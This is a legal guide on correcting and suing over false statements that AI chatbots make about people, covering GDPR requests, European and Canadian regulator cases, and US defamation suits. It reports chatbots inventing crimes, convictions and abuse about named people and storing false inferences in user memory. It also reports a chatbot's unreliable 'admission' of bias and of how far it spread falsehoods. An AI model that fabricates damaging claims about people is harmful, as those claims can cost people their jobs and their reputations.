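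| Where the falsehood is | Access | Correction | Use during a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | The company can copy the entry and its source | Edit the entry and everything based on it | Set the entry aside |
| Output | The company can copy saved answers | Annotate or delete the copy, and prevent repeats | Block the claim temporarily |
| Weights | No list of facts exists to copy | Fine-tuning or unlearning, without a guarantee | Only the output can be blocked |

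### Correcting an inference

The Court held in *Nowak* that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data, so an inferred attribute can be too. Whether the user can have it corrected depends on its content.

The strongest argument against correction comes from *YS and others*, a 2014 ruling about applicants for Dutch residence permits. The Court held that the legal analysis in their files wasn't itself personal data, and that applicants could check the facts it relied on and have them rectified, but not the analysis. A chatbot company could argue the same about its system's guesses. If the system estimated a 60 percent chance that the accountant was a nurse, then "60 percent likely to be a nurse" is an accurate record of its estimate.

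That defense fails once the system treats the guess as a fact. The entry "User is a nurse" is a factual claim that her employment contract can disprove. Even if the entry keeps its 60 percent estimate, she can supply the missing fact under Article 16, which also covers incomplete data, and a company that kept the old estimate afterward would be ignoring better evidence. An evaluation such as "has narcissistic tendencies" is harder to correct, because no document can prove or disprove it. She can ask the company to add her own statement, or object under Article 21 to the company drawing such conclusions at all.

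Erasure is usually a better demand than correction when a chatbot has guessed at a user's health, religion or sexuality. The Court ruled in 2022 that data can fall under the GDPR's special protection for sensitive information even when they reveal it only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that this protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A company that stores "User has Crohn's disease" because a user once asked about a colleague's diet therefore normally needs her explicit consent. If she hasn't given it, she can demand deletion for unlawful processing without having to prove that she doesn't have the disease.

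### The Digital Omnibus has not changed the definitions

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus. Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* says the package would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data. By narrowing the definition, the change could have made it easier for a company to argue that its model's weights contain no personal data.

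The member states rejected the new definition. A draft from February 2026 had already dropped it, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the common position that the member states agreed on October 21, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that it keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split in its largest group. For now, the GDPR's old definitions still apply.

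noyb's *AI* (2026) objects to a proposed Article 88bis, which it says would make nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. noyb campaigns against the proposal, but even as noyb describes it, the article concerns whether a company may use the data, not whether the data must be accurate. Users could still demand correction, but it would probably become harder to demand erasure on the ground of unlawful processing.

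### A request about a false memory

The user should send the request through the company's privacy form or to the contact in its privacy policy, preferably from the email address on her account. The company can ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts, so there is no need to send a passport at the start. For the accountant, the request could read:

> I am writing about the account registered to this email address. Your memory feature has stored the statement "User works night shifts as a nurse". This is false. I am an accountant and have never been a nurse. It appears to come from a March 3, 2026 message that my brother typed about himself.
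>
> Under Articles 15, 16, 18 and 19 of the GDPR, please:
>
> 1. Correct this statement and correct or delete everything you derived from it, including the statement that I prefer to train in the late afternoon.
> 2. Stop using these statements while you check them.
> 3. Send me a copy of everything your memory feature holds about me, including anything my settings do not show, with the date and source of each item and whether I stated it or you inferred it.
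> 4. Tell everyone who received the false statement that you have corrected it, and tell me who they are.
> 5. Confirm what you changed, where and when.

She should attach the false answer, the list of its sources, the memory summary as it stood before any edits, and the message from March. If the company asks for proof of her job, a pay slip with the amounts blacked out should be enough.

She will probably get a standard message explaining how to edit memories in the settings. She can follow those instructions, but they address only part of her request. A complete reply would include the copy of her data and an explanation of what happened to the conclusions based on the false entry.

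### A request about an invention

Suppose the accountant types her full name into the same chatbot, with personalization and web search off, and it tells her that a court convicted her of fraud. She asks again in nine new chats, and three of the ten answers mention a conviction, each with a different date, so it is probably an invention. Her request could read:

> On November 20, 2026, your chatbot answered a question about who I am by stating that a court had convicted me of fraud. No one has ever charged me with a crime. I asked the same question ten times in separate chats, and three answers contained this claim. I attach all ten, with the exact question, the times and the model's name. I make the following requests under Articles 5(1)(d), 15, 16, 17 and 18 of the GDPR. Please take every reasonable step to stop your service from making this claim about me, however someone words the question,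 including when the chatbot addresses me as "you". Please block the claim while you investigate. Tell me whether your training data, logs or other records contain information about me, and where it came from. If you believe your model contains no personal data about me, explain how you checked. If you use a filter, tell me what triggers it and whether it also blocks true information about me or about people with the same name. If you cannot correct the model, tell me which methods you considered, why you rejected them, and whether your next model will include the correction. Please do not use the false answers for training, but keep a copy until this dispute is over.

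Article 18 lets a person ask a company to keep data that she needs for a legal claim. This matters because the company might otherwise delete the only independent record of what its chatbot wrote.

She should expect a weaker reply than for the memory entry. Holmen got what noyb calls a "template-answer". The company may say that its model can make mistakes and that the company can't correct individual facts but can offer a block or erasure. For an invented crime, she can reasonably accept a block if it works. She can test it by repeating the question in 30 new chats, as she would after correcting a memory. She should then vary the wording in a second round, because a filter may catch only the original question.

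### If the company refuses

If the company refuses, it must give its reasons within one month and tell her that she can complain or go to court. Before she does either, it is worth sending a short second letter that lists the numbered items the company didn't answer and sets a deadline, such as 14 days. A company that sent a template by mistake may then correct it.

She can then complain for free to the data protection authority where she lives or works or where the violation took place. She should attach both letters, proof of when she sent them, the replies, and new dated examples of the false claim. It also helps to name the order she wants. Under Article 58, the authority can order the company to comply with her request, bring its processing into line with the GDPR, or temporarily stop using the data. noyb requested the last two for Holmen. It relied only on the accuracy principle, not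 on Article 16, so the case doesn't depend on whether his own letter to OpenAI was a proper request for rectification.

A nonprofit such as noyb can file the complaint on her behalf. If the authority tells her nothing about the complaint's progress or outcome for three months, she can take the authority to court under Article 78.

She can also sue the company in the country where she lives, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that she doesn't have to wait for the authority to finish handling her complaint. Only a court can award her compensation. A lawsuit costs money, and the loser may have to pay the other side's fees, so it makes little sense over a false hobby or job title. If an employer or a bank has seen an invented conviction, it makes sense for her to get legal advice early and keep evidence of who saw it and what harm it caused.

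## How regulators have handled complaints about false personal data

By March 2026, no European authority had ruled on any of the three best-known complaints about false statements by ChatGPT: Lukasz Olejnik's in Poland, Max Schrems's in Austria and Arve Hjalmar Holmen's in Norway. Schrems's and Holmen's complaints are now in Ireland, and a new complaint against OpenAI would probably end up there too, wherever in the EU the user lives.

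The GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule applies when a company's data processing affects people in several countries. The data protection authority in the country of the company's main European office takes the lead, and the other authorities work with it. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so each national authority could act on its own until February 15, 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

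### Three complaints without a decision

noyb filed Schrems's complaint about his date of birth on April 29, 2024, and asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop shop. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, the authority first tried to arrange a settlement and warned that it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland. In June, OpenAI answered Schrems's access request, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. In July, the authority withheld a letter from OpenAI as confidential, then confirmed eleven days later that it wasn't. In September, it concluded that the case wasn't Austria's alone to decide.

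The DPC passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units on January 20, 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it. At the end of 2025, the log had no later entry and listed the case as pending.

Holmen's complaint about the invented murders reached Ireland faster. noyb filed it in Norway on March 20, 2025, and by June 30 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had taken the lead on the case and sent an update. noyb still listed the case as pending in January 2026.

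Olejnik complained in 2023, when Poland's authority could still act alone, and the authority opened an investigation. But as of March 2026, no European authority except Italy's had issued a decision on ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The commentary suggests that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen several national investigations, but it is unclear whether the Polish one was among them.

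A user can still complain to her local authority, which will forward the complaint. She should ask for the date of the transfer and the Irish reference number, or she may find it hard to tell which authority is responsible for a delay.

### Italy's fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, went further than any other in Europe. On March 30, 2023, it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers were sometimes inaccurate. Twelve days later, it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. One condition, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), was a tool that would let anyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT, have inaccurate data about them corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had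 to delete the data.

OpenAI first replied that it had built a form for objections and deletions, and that people who wanted a correction could use the same form or send an email while the company looked into the matter. By November 2023, it was telling the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning the model. Where that wasn't enough, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether. Five months later, noyb attacked this approach in Schrems's complaint.

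On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The law firm summary in Portolano Cavallo's *ChatGPT Italian Data Protection Authority issued 15 million euro fine* lists a breach of the accuracy principle among the grounds, but the fine probably didn't cover accuracy. The Garante had accused OpenAI of producing inaccurate output. But the court that later reviewed the fine, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), lists five breaches, and accuracy is not among them:

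- failing to report a data breach to the Garante
- failing to show a legal basis for training the models
- giving people too little information about how it used their data
- not checking users' ages
- not carrying out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2024) also cited the data breach, the legal basis, the lack of information and the missing age checks when it announced the fine.

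The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, most likely passed the accuracy charge to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). It fined OpenAI only for breaches it considered finished by February 15, 2024, and sent the DPC its files on those it considered ongoing. Inaccuracy would naturally belong with the ongoing breaches, since ChatGPT was still making false statements about people.

On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings on January 26, 2024, 20 days before the DPC recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the recognition. The court held that the power to decide belongs to whichever authority is competent at the time of the final decision, so the Garante should have handed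 over the entire case in February 2024.

The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which it treated as an authoritative guide though it isn't binding. The Garante had read the opinion as covering only ongoing breaches, but the court pointed out that the opinion says it "mainly" concerns such breaches, which doesn't exclude others. The court also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine the breaches before knowing which authority could rule on them.

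The court's rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company change its regulator mid-case by opening an office in another country. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the reasoning is unpersuasive and leaves an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT launched. They wrote after the court's full reasons became available on May 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

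The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the judgment doesn't clear the company. As of March 2026, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal because it had not yet seen the court's reasons. Anyone relying on the judgment should check whether the Garante has appealed since.

### What OpenAI can find in its training data

One complaint that did reach a conclusion in Ireland concerned access to personal data rather than its accuracy. It is still useful to someone trying to trace a false claim, because OpenAI had to explain how it searches its training data.

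A person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data it had used to train its models. They were dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch data protection authority that October. The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) shows that the complaint took six months to reach the DPC, which took almost six more to write to OpenAI. The company then sent the complainant a copy of the data it held and information about how it trains its models.

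When the complainant objected that this still didn't give them easy access to their data, OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people and doesn't link information to identities. OpenAI can search the data for an identifier it has verified, such as an email address, but this won't find every passage about the person. It searched for the complainant's address and didn't find it. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

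A search like this can't show that the chatbot invented a claim. If the accountant asked where her supposed fraud conviction came from, a search for her email address would miss a news report that gave only her name. It would also miss a report about another woman with the same name, which could be the source of the error.

The DPC gave the complainant a deadline to say whether they were still dissatisfied. They didn't reply, so the DPC treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. It closed the case on May 9, 2025, 19 months after the complaint, without ruling on whether OpenAI's search was good enough. A complainant who wants a ruling should therefore answer every letter from the authority, even if only to repeat an earlier objection.

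### What Canada's regulators found about accuracy

Canadian regulators examined accuracy much more closely. The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023 after a complaint about consent, and a month later replaced it with one run jointly with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators published their findings on May 6, 2026, in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

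The findings cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI retired the first in July 2024 and the second in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators considered the company's newer safeguards but didn't assess its newer models.

Canada's federal law requires personal information to be as accurate, complete and up to date as its intended use demands, so ChatGPT's answers don't have to be perfect. OpenAI described its purpose as building models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word, and a false biography might be accurate enough for that purpose.

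The regulators looked at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. Its policies let users ask for someone's biography, or use ChatGPT to support decisions about employment as long as a human reviews them. A mistake that may not matter much in a wedding speech could lose someone a job if it appears in an assessment of their application. The regulators concluded that users need to know how accurate the personal information is to judge whether it is good enough for their purpose. This is a sensible response to the argument that language models aren't meant to state facts, because a company that permits uses that depend on facts should tell people how far they can rely on the answers.

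OpenAI confirmed to the regulators that it had never measured how accurate GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about people. It had tested the models on nine subjects, such as history and code, and found that GPT-4 was about 70 to 80 percent accurate, on average 19 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5. The regulators calculated from these results that between 20 and 50 percent of answers were wrong. OpenAI objected, fairly, that the tests didn't measure overall accuracy or the accuracy of personal information. It also cited an outside study that put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 3 percent, but that study measured only the errors models make when they summarize a document they have been given.

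The regulators also tested ChatGPT themselves between November 2023 and May 2024. In one test, it wrongly linked an academic to a research project and confirmed the claim when asked. The regulators report such examples but no error rate of their own.

OpenAI argued that it warned users not to rely on ChatGPT for facts. The regulators found the warnings insufficient for several reasons. The permanent notice ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") was in small gray type below the text box, away from the answer. Some answers included a caveat about the model's last update, but ChatGPT didn't always repeat it later in the conversation. Users also had little to check the answers against, because GPT-3.5 never gave sources and GPT-4 gave them only when it searched the web.

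Better warnings would help an employer who asks about a job applicant, but they would do much less for the applicant, who may never learn that the employer asked.

### When OpenAI can't tell who is asking

According to the regulators, when OpenAI received a request for correction, it first checked that the information was about the person making the request, then tried to get the model to repeat the claim. If the claim was false, OpenAI might fine-tune the model. If that wasn't possible, it added the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. The regulators accepted that blocking might sometimes be the only workable alternative to correction.

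OpenAI would neither correct nor block a claim about someone if it couldn't match the person to the claim, for example because they had a common name and nothing else tied the claim to them. The company gave the regulators no figures on how often this happened. All four authorities found that it had failed to give people the ability to correct their data.

OpenAI asks for proof that the information is about the person complaining. This can be absurd when the claim is invented, because it may contain no true details to match to them. Holmen's case was easier because his name is unusual and the story got his home town right. It helps someone with a common name to point out any true details in the answer, such as an employer or a town. If there are none, it helps to show that the question identified the person, for example by naming their employer.

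### What OpenAI changed and promised

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it already complied with the laws in most respects. But it had introduced several new measures during the investigation and promised more after talks with the regulators. The table compares these measures with the main recommendations on accuracy, correction and access.

| What the regulators recommended | What OpenAI did or promised |
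|---|---|
| Measure how accurate ChatGPT's answers are about people | Published test results, including for questions about people |
| Make warnings more prominent and state the level of accuracy | Promised a blog post for Canadians with a link to its article "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" |
| Give sources for personal information and mark facts that have none | Added web search with links, though it doesn't run for every question |
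| Let people correct their data effectively | Can prompt ChatGPT to search the web when asked about someone who has requested a correction, and can block single details about public figures |
| Make data exports readable and explain how to challenge errors | Promised both within six months, by November 6, 2026 |

Noyb objected that OpenAI could hide Schrems's date of birth only by blocking everything else about him. The ability to block a single detail about a public figure answers that objection.

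Web search is less useful to a private person because, if no page mentions her, a search finds nothing that could correct the model. OpenAI also developed a tool that masks private individuals' names in training data. This should stop models from learning some false rumors, but it doesn't prevent them from making up false claims.

The published test results are encouraging but mostly cover well-known people. In an older test without web search, OpenAI's models answered between 15.5 and 70 percent of questions about people correctly. In a different test, GPT-5 wrote biographies of notable people with a hallucination rate of 3.7 percent without web search and 1.0 percent with it. If these rates are shares of individual claims and errors are independent, a biography with 30 claims has about a 68 percent chance of containing at least one error without search (1 − 0.963^30) and about a 26 percent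 chance with it (1 − 0.99^30).

The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's measures even though they differed in many respects from the recommendations. This was lenient on accuracy. The regulators noted that web search didn't fully resolve their concerns because it isn't always active. A link in a blog post is also a weak substitute for a prominent warning beside the answer. OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports with evidence until it has kept all its promises.

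### Why the four authorities reached different conclusions

| Authority | Accuracy | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Alberta | Breach | Breach |
| British Columbia | Breach if the answer was used for a decision affecting the person or went to another organization | Breach |
| Quebec | No finding | Breach, conditionally resolved |

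"Conditionally resolved" means that the authority found a breach but accepted the company's measures and promises as a remedy, provided the company carries them out.

The authorities reached different conclusions mainly because their laws differ. Quebec's accuracy rule applies only when an organization uses the information to make a decision about the person, and its authority saw no evidence of such use in ChatGPT's case. British Columbia's rule is also narrower than the federal one.

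Alberta and British Columbia also concluded that OpenAI had built its models on data scraped from the web without the consent their laws require, and that it had no way to obtain that consent. The new measures couldn't fix this, so the two provinces left the matter unresolved.

### Complaints about a chatbot's memory

None of these cases was about a memory feature. The European complaints concerned false answers and access to data, Italy fined OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT, and memory was not one of the seven issues in the Canadian investigation.

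The Canadian reasoning could still help a user whose chatbot has stored a false memory about them, because the federal law, like the GDPR, judges accuracy by the purpose of the data. The narrower provincial rules might also apply to some inferred attributes. When OpenAI places an adult in ChatGPT's teen version because it has misjudged her age, it arguably makes a decision about her based on inaccurate information. Quebec and British Columbia also require organizations to keep information used to make such a decision for at least a year, which could preserve the evidence.

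The remedies that the federal commissioner accepted would do little about a chatbot's false memory about a user. A web search can't establish, for example, whether an accountant works nights. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes training its models not to guess traits such as intelligence or sexual orientation from images, video or audio, but it includes no similar safeguard for guesses based on what users type.

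### Has enforcement failed?

There is a strong case that European enforcement has failed. In 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT, and France alone received at least five complaints. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, all this activity led to one final decision, which the court in Rome then annulled. Without decisions, nobody knows whether a blocklist satisfies the right to rectification, and each new complainant must argue the point again.

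The same commentary argues that pressure from regulators changed products without a lasting fine. Within weeks of Italy's ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check. The DPC later persuaded Meta to delay training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts by almost a year, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok after the DPC took it to court. But both Irish successes concerned training data rather than false statements about people.

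Regulators' effect on false statements is harder to judge. OpenAI added web search and improved its models' accuracy while under investigation, but it had commercial reasons to do both. It told the Garante that it was working on accuracy because better answers would make ChatGPT more useful. The blocking of individual details is better evidence of outside pressure, because it has little commercial value and addresses a problem that complainants had raised.

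On balance, regulators have done more for ChatGPT's users in general than for the people who complained. Someone who wants a false claim removed soon should focus on a well-documented request to the company and treat a complaint to a regulator as a slow backup. If OpenAI says it can only block her name entirely, she can cite its statement to the Canadian regulators that it can block single details about public figures, and ask why it can't do the same for her.

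## When a false statement about the user is defamation

A user who has lost a job over a chatbot's false claim may want compensation as well as a correction, and the traditional way to seek it is to sue for defamation. But a false claim made only to the person it concerns generally isn't defamation in US or English law, however serious the accusation. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, and a statement that only she has read can't change what other people think of her.

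A false statement made only to the person it is about is not defamation because it lacks what lawyers call publication, the communication of the statement to someone else. The statement doesn't have to appear in print. An Illinois appellate opinion gives the example of a person who falsely accuses another of doing business with terrorists. If only the accused person hears it, there is no defamation, but one other listener is enough for publication.

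An opinion in *Pate v. Tyee Motor Inn*, a Washington State case, takes the same definition from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. In *Romer v. Portnick*, a New York judge ruled in 1974 that remarks in a coffee shop were defamatory, but still had to ask whether anyone apart from the parties had heard them. English courts have long applied the rule too. In *Pullman v Hill* (1891), the Court of Appeal treated a letter as published because clerks had read it, in addition to the people it accused.

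### How the statement can reach someone else

Other users may receive the same claim. Suppose, as before, that a chatbot without web search mentions an invented fraud conviction in three of ten answers about the accountant. If two other people have asked the same question with the same settings, the chance that at least one received the claim is 1 − 0.7^2, or 51 percent. For five people, it is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the rate, though, and a court would still want evidence that anyone had asked.

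Testimony from a colleague who saw the claim is much better evidence than a calculation. The accountant shouldn't recruit friends to ask the chatbot about her so that the claim counts as published, because US courts often treat a plaintiff who arranged the publication as having consented to it.

A false memory is less likely to reach strangers, since the product uses it only in her account. But other people may use that account or see her screen. In cases about letters, English courts asked whether the sender should have expected someone else to open them. In 1915, a court found no publication when a butler opened a letter out of curiosity. In 1962, the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of publication where a husband opened his wife's letter because he took it for election material. A court would probably be more likely to find publication if a relative saw the false memory on the family tablet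 than if a thief guessed the password and read it.

An employer may be able to read the chats or memory entries in a business account, and a manager who reads them is a third party. It is less clear whether a claim counts as published if only the chatbot company's staff read it. Virginia CLE's *Publication of the Communication* (2022), a chapter in a handbook for lawyers, notes that Virginia courts have debated whether communications inside a company can count. The opinion in *Pate v. Tyee Motor Inn* treats an internal letter as published because at least two other employees had read it.

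An AI agent that acts in other programs on the user's behalf may also include a false memory about her in an email or a form. The recipient is a third party, but the message arrives in the user's name, so the company can argue that she published the statement herself. That argument is strong if she read the message and pressed "send", but much weaker if the agent added the claim and sent the message without showing it to her.

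Courts disagree about whether a person can sue over a false statement that she repeated to others herself, which lawyers call "self-defamation". Most of the cases involve a dismissed worker who has to tell the next employer why the last one fired her. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted in 1986 that this can count as publication if the worker had no real choice. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused to adopt the doctrine in 2004. Supporters argue that the employer created a situation in which an honest answer spreads the accusation. Critics answer that plaintiffs could increase their own damages by repeating the claim, and that employers would stop giving reasons for dismissals. Even in a state that accepts the doctrine, a chatbot user would usually struggle to win, because nobody forces her to tell an employer what a chatbot said about her.

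### Three US cases and who received the statements

*Walters v. OpenAI* was probably the first US libel suit over ChatGPT's output, according to *Large Libel Models*, law professor Eugene Volokh's series of posts at Reason. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was made up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, but Walters sued OpenAI over it. Thyagarajan (2025), in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, reports that Tracie Cason, a Superior Court judge in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ended the case on May 19, 2025. She gave OpenAI summary judgment, a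 decision on the evidence without a trial.

*Starbuck v. Google* is at a much earlier stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included accusations of rape and of abusing an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and claims that he had a criminal record. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At that stage, a judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win.

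Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, Google's first chatbot. Bard did make false statements about Starbuck in 2023, but the 22 statements he is suing over were made after Google had merged it into Gemini.

Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received the statements. He also mentions two unnamed people, a woman who asked him whether assault allegations were true and someone who believed he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He also relies on a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck himself might have been the only recipient of the 22 statements, but had to infer at this stage that he wasn't. That inference is generous because a model can make up a different accusation each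 time, as ChatGPT did with Holmen, so a stranger who received some falsehood about Starbuck may not have received any of the 22. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that identifying the two unnamed people could become a problem.

James Keene has more specific evidence of publication. He helped the FBI from prison by befriending a suspected killer, a story that Apple TV dramatized in "Black Bird". He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, called him a murderer serving a life sentence. The suspected killer was serving a life sentence, so the system may have mixed up the two men. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the new version of the complaint that Keene filed on October 14, which names people who, he says, saw the same or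 similar results.

*When ChatGPT Lies*, a June 2026 overview by the law firm Benesch, concluded that the early plaintiffs were struggling. The two later rulings improve their position, but only Walters's case had reached a decision on the evidence, and he lost.

### What makes a statement false and defamatory

A false statement is defamatory only if it would also harm the subject's reputation. "Works night shifts as a nurse" doesn't meet this requirement even if the accountant's whole office sees it, because nobody would think less of her. An invented crime or a false claim that she cheats her clients would easily meet it.

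Partly true statements are harder to judge. The US securities regulator, the SEC, accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud, but he settled without admitting it, and the court had ruled against him only for failing to register a securities offering. Grybniak sued Google and X because their AI systems allegedly reported that a federal court had found him responsible for deceptive conduct or fraud. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), Volokh notes that Grok's answer seems right about what it attributes to the SEC but wrong about what it attributes to a court.

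US courts generally overlook small errors if the gist of a statement is true. Whether Grybniak's complaint succeeds may therefore depend on whether a court's finding sounds much worse than a regulator's accusation. A memory feature could make the same kind of error by shortening "the police charged me with theft and a jury acquitted me" to "User has a history of theft".

### Whether a reader would take the statement as fact

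In *Walters*, Judge Cason considered what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood and concluded that ChatGPT's output didn't communicate "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before and had received OpenAI's general warnings. According to AEI, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period of the lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted he hadn't believed the answer.

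This result is easy to defend on the facts of the case, because ChatGPT had given Riehl specific reasons to doubt that answer. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a much weaker reason for doubt, because it appears beside true and false answers alike. According to Eric Goldman's blog, if such notices were enough to prevent liability, lawsuits like this one would be pointless.

Google tried the same defense against Starbuck. Adams wrote that Delaware law doesn't require the recipient to believe the statement, only that someone would understand it as defamatory. She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers yet, because she had no evidence of what each user had seen. Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin considered it a factual dispute whether a disclaimer had appeared, so he couldn't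 dismiss the case on that ground.

In one of the posts that Reason lists, Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. This seems right, because a manager who reads that an applicant may have a fraud conviction could choose someone else without being certain it is true. The same post quotes a warning that false answers can become more dangerous as models improve, because people learn to trust the models.

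A false memory may also reach the reader without any disclaimer. If an agent puts it in an email, the recipient sees an ordinary message from the user and has little reason to suspect that a model invented part of it.

### Fault, and warnings that the company ignored

Walters, Starbuck and Keene must meet a stricter standard than most users would, because courts treat them as public figures, in some cases only on certain subjects. In Starbuck's case, the parties agreed to this for the purposes of the motion. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In most US states, a private person must prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

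Even proving negligence requires evidence of what the company should have done. Cason found that Walters had identified no procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed. Walters argued that releasing a model known to invent facts was negligent in itself, but Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to prevent errors industry-leading, and Walters didn't challenge this. According to Eric Goldman's blog, relying on industry practice is a problem because OpenAI more or less sets the standard for its own industry.

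A user whose chatbot has stored a false memory about her may be able to supply the evidence that Walters lacked. She could show that developers know how to record who made a statement, and that her chatbot still stored its own guess as something she had said. The company could reply that checking who said what also discards true information and misses some errors. A jury might side with either, but the dispute would be about a particular design.

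Starbuck's case depends heavily on what Google did after he complained. He first complained publicly about false statements on December 13, 2023, and a Google employee contacted him that day. In February 2024, she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He then sent two letters, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, which reached Google's legal department. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter, and the last came eleven weeks after the first letter. Google had very little time to fix its model before the first statement, but the last is harder to excuse if the letters identified the accusations. Adams hadn't seen the letters and assumed for now that they might have identified them.

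To prove actual malice, Starbuck will have to show what the people responsible for the outputs knew, because knowledge elsewhere in the company isn't enough. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers didn't inform its engineers. Adams would not rule out that the legal department was among those responsible, especially since many people work on such products.

Keene complained in May 2025 about the supposed life sentence, and he says Google privately apologized for an unknown error. According to his new complaint, an AI Overview on June 15, 2026 again stated that he was sentenced to life without parole. That is his best evidence, because he had already reported the claim. The new complaint also covers a later description of him as a drug "kingpin", but a company warned about one false claim doesn't necessarily know that a different one is false.

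Companies can argue that a model may repeat an error despite their best efforts. Google objected that Starbuck hadn't explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no binding authority that required Starbuck to do so in his complaint. The point will matter more at trial. If a company could have blocked the false statement with a filter and didn't try, its argument that repetition was unavoidable is much less convincing.

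A user should therefore report the exact words and ask in writing for a retraction before suing. This creates a record of what the company knew and can also affect damages. Walters couldn't get punitive damages, which punish the defendant, partly because he hadn't made the retraction request that Georgia requires.

### When the chatbot "admits" it

Two of Starbuck's allegations come from Google's own AI: the figure of 2,843,917 users and a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly lying, and that his prompts might have led to this output.

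Adams accepted both allegations for the purposes of the motion. She wrote that the AI might be able to track its users or understand its own design, and that nobody had yet examined the evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, uses the judge's word "sensational" for the theory that the second answer proves actual malice.

Both answers are poor evidence by themselves, as a chatbot's accounts of its own behavior usually are. Being exact doesn't make the seven-digit number more reliable. A chatbot also probably can't make an admission on Google's behalf, as an executive could. The answers may be most useful to Starbuck for having helped his case reach discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. Google's logs, if it still has them, could show whether anyone else received the 22 statements, and its design records could show whether engineers singled him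 out.

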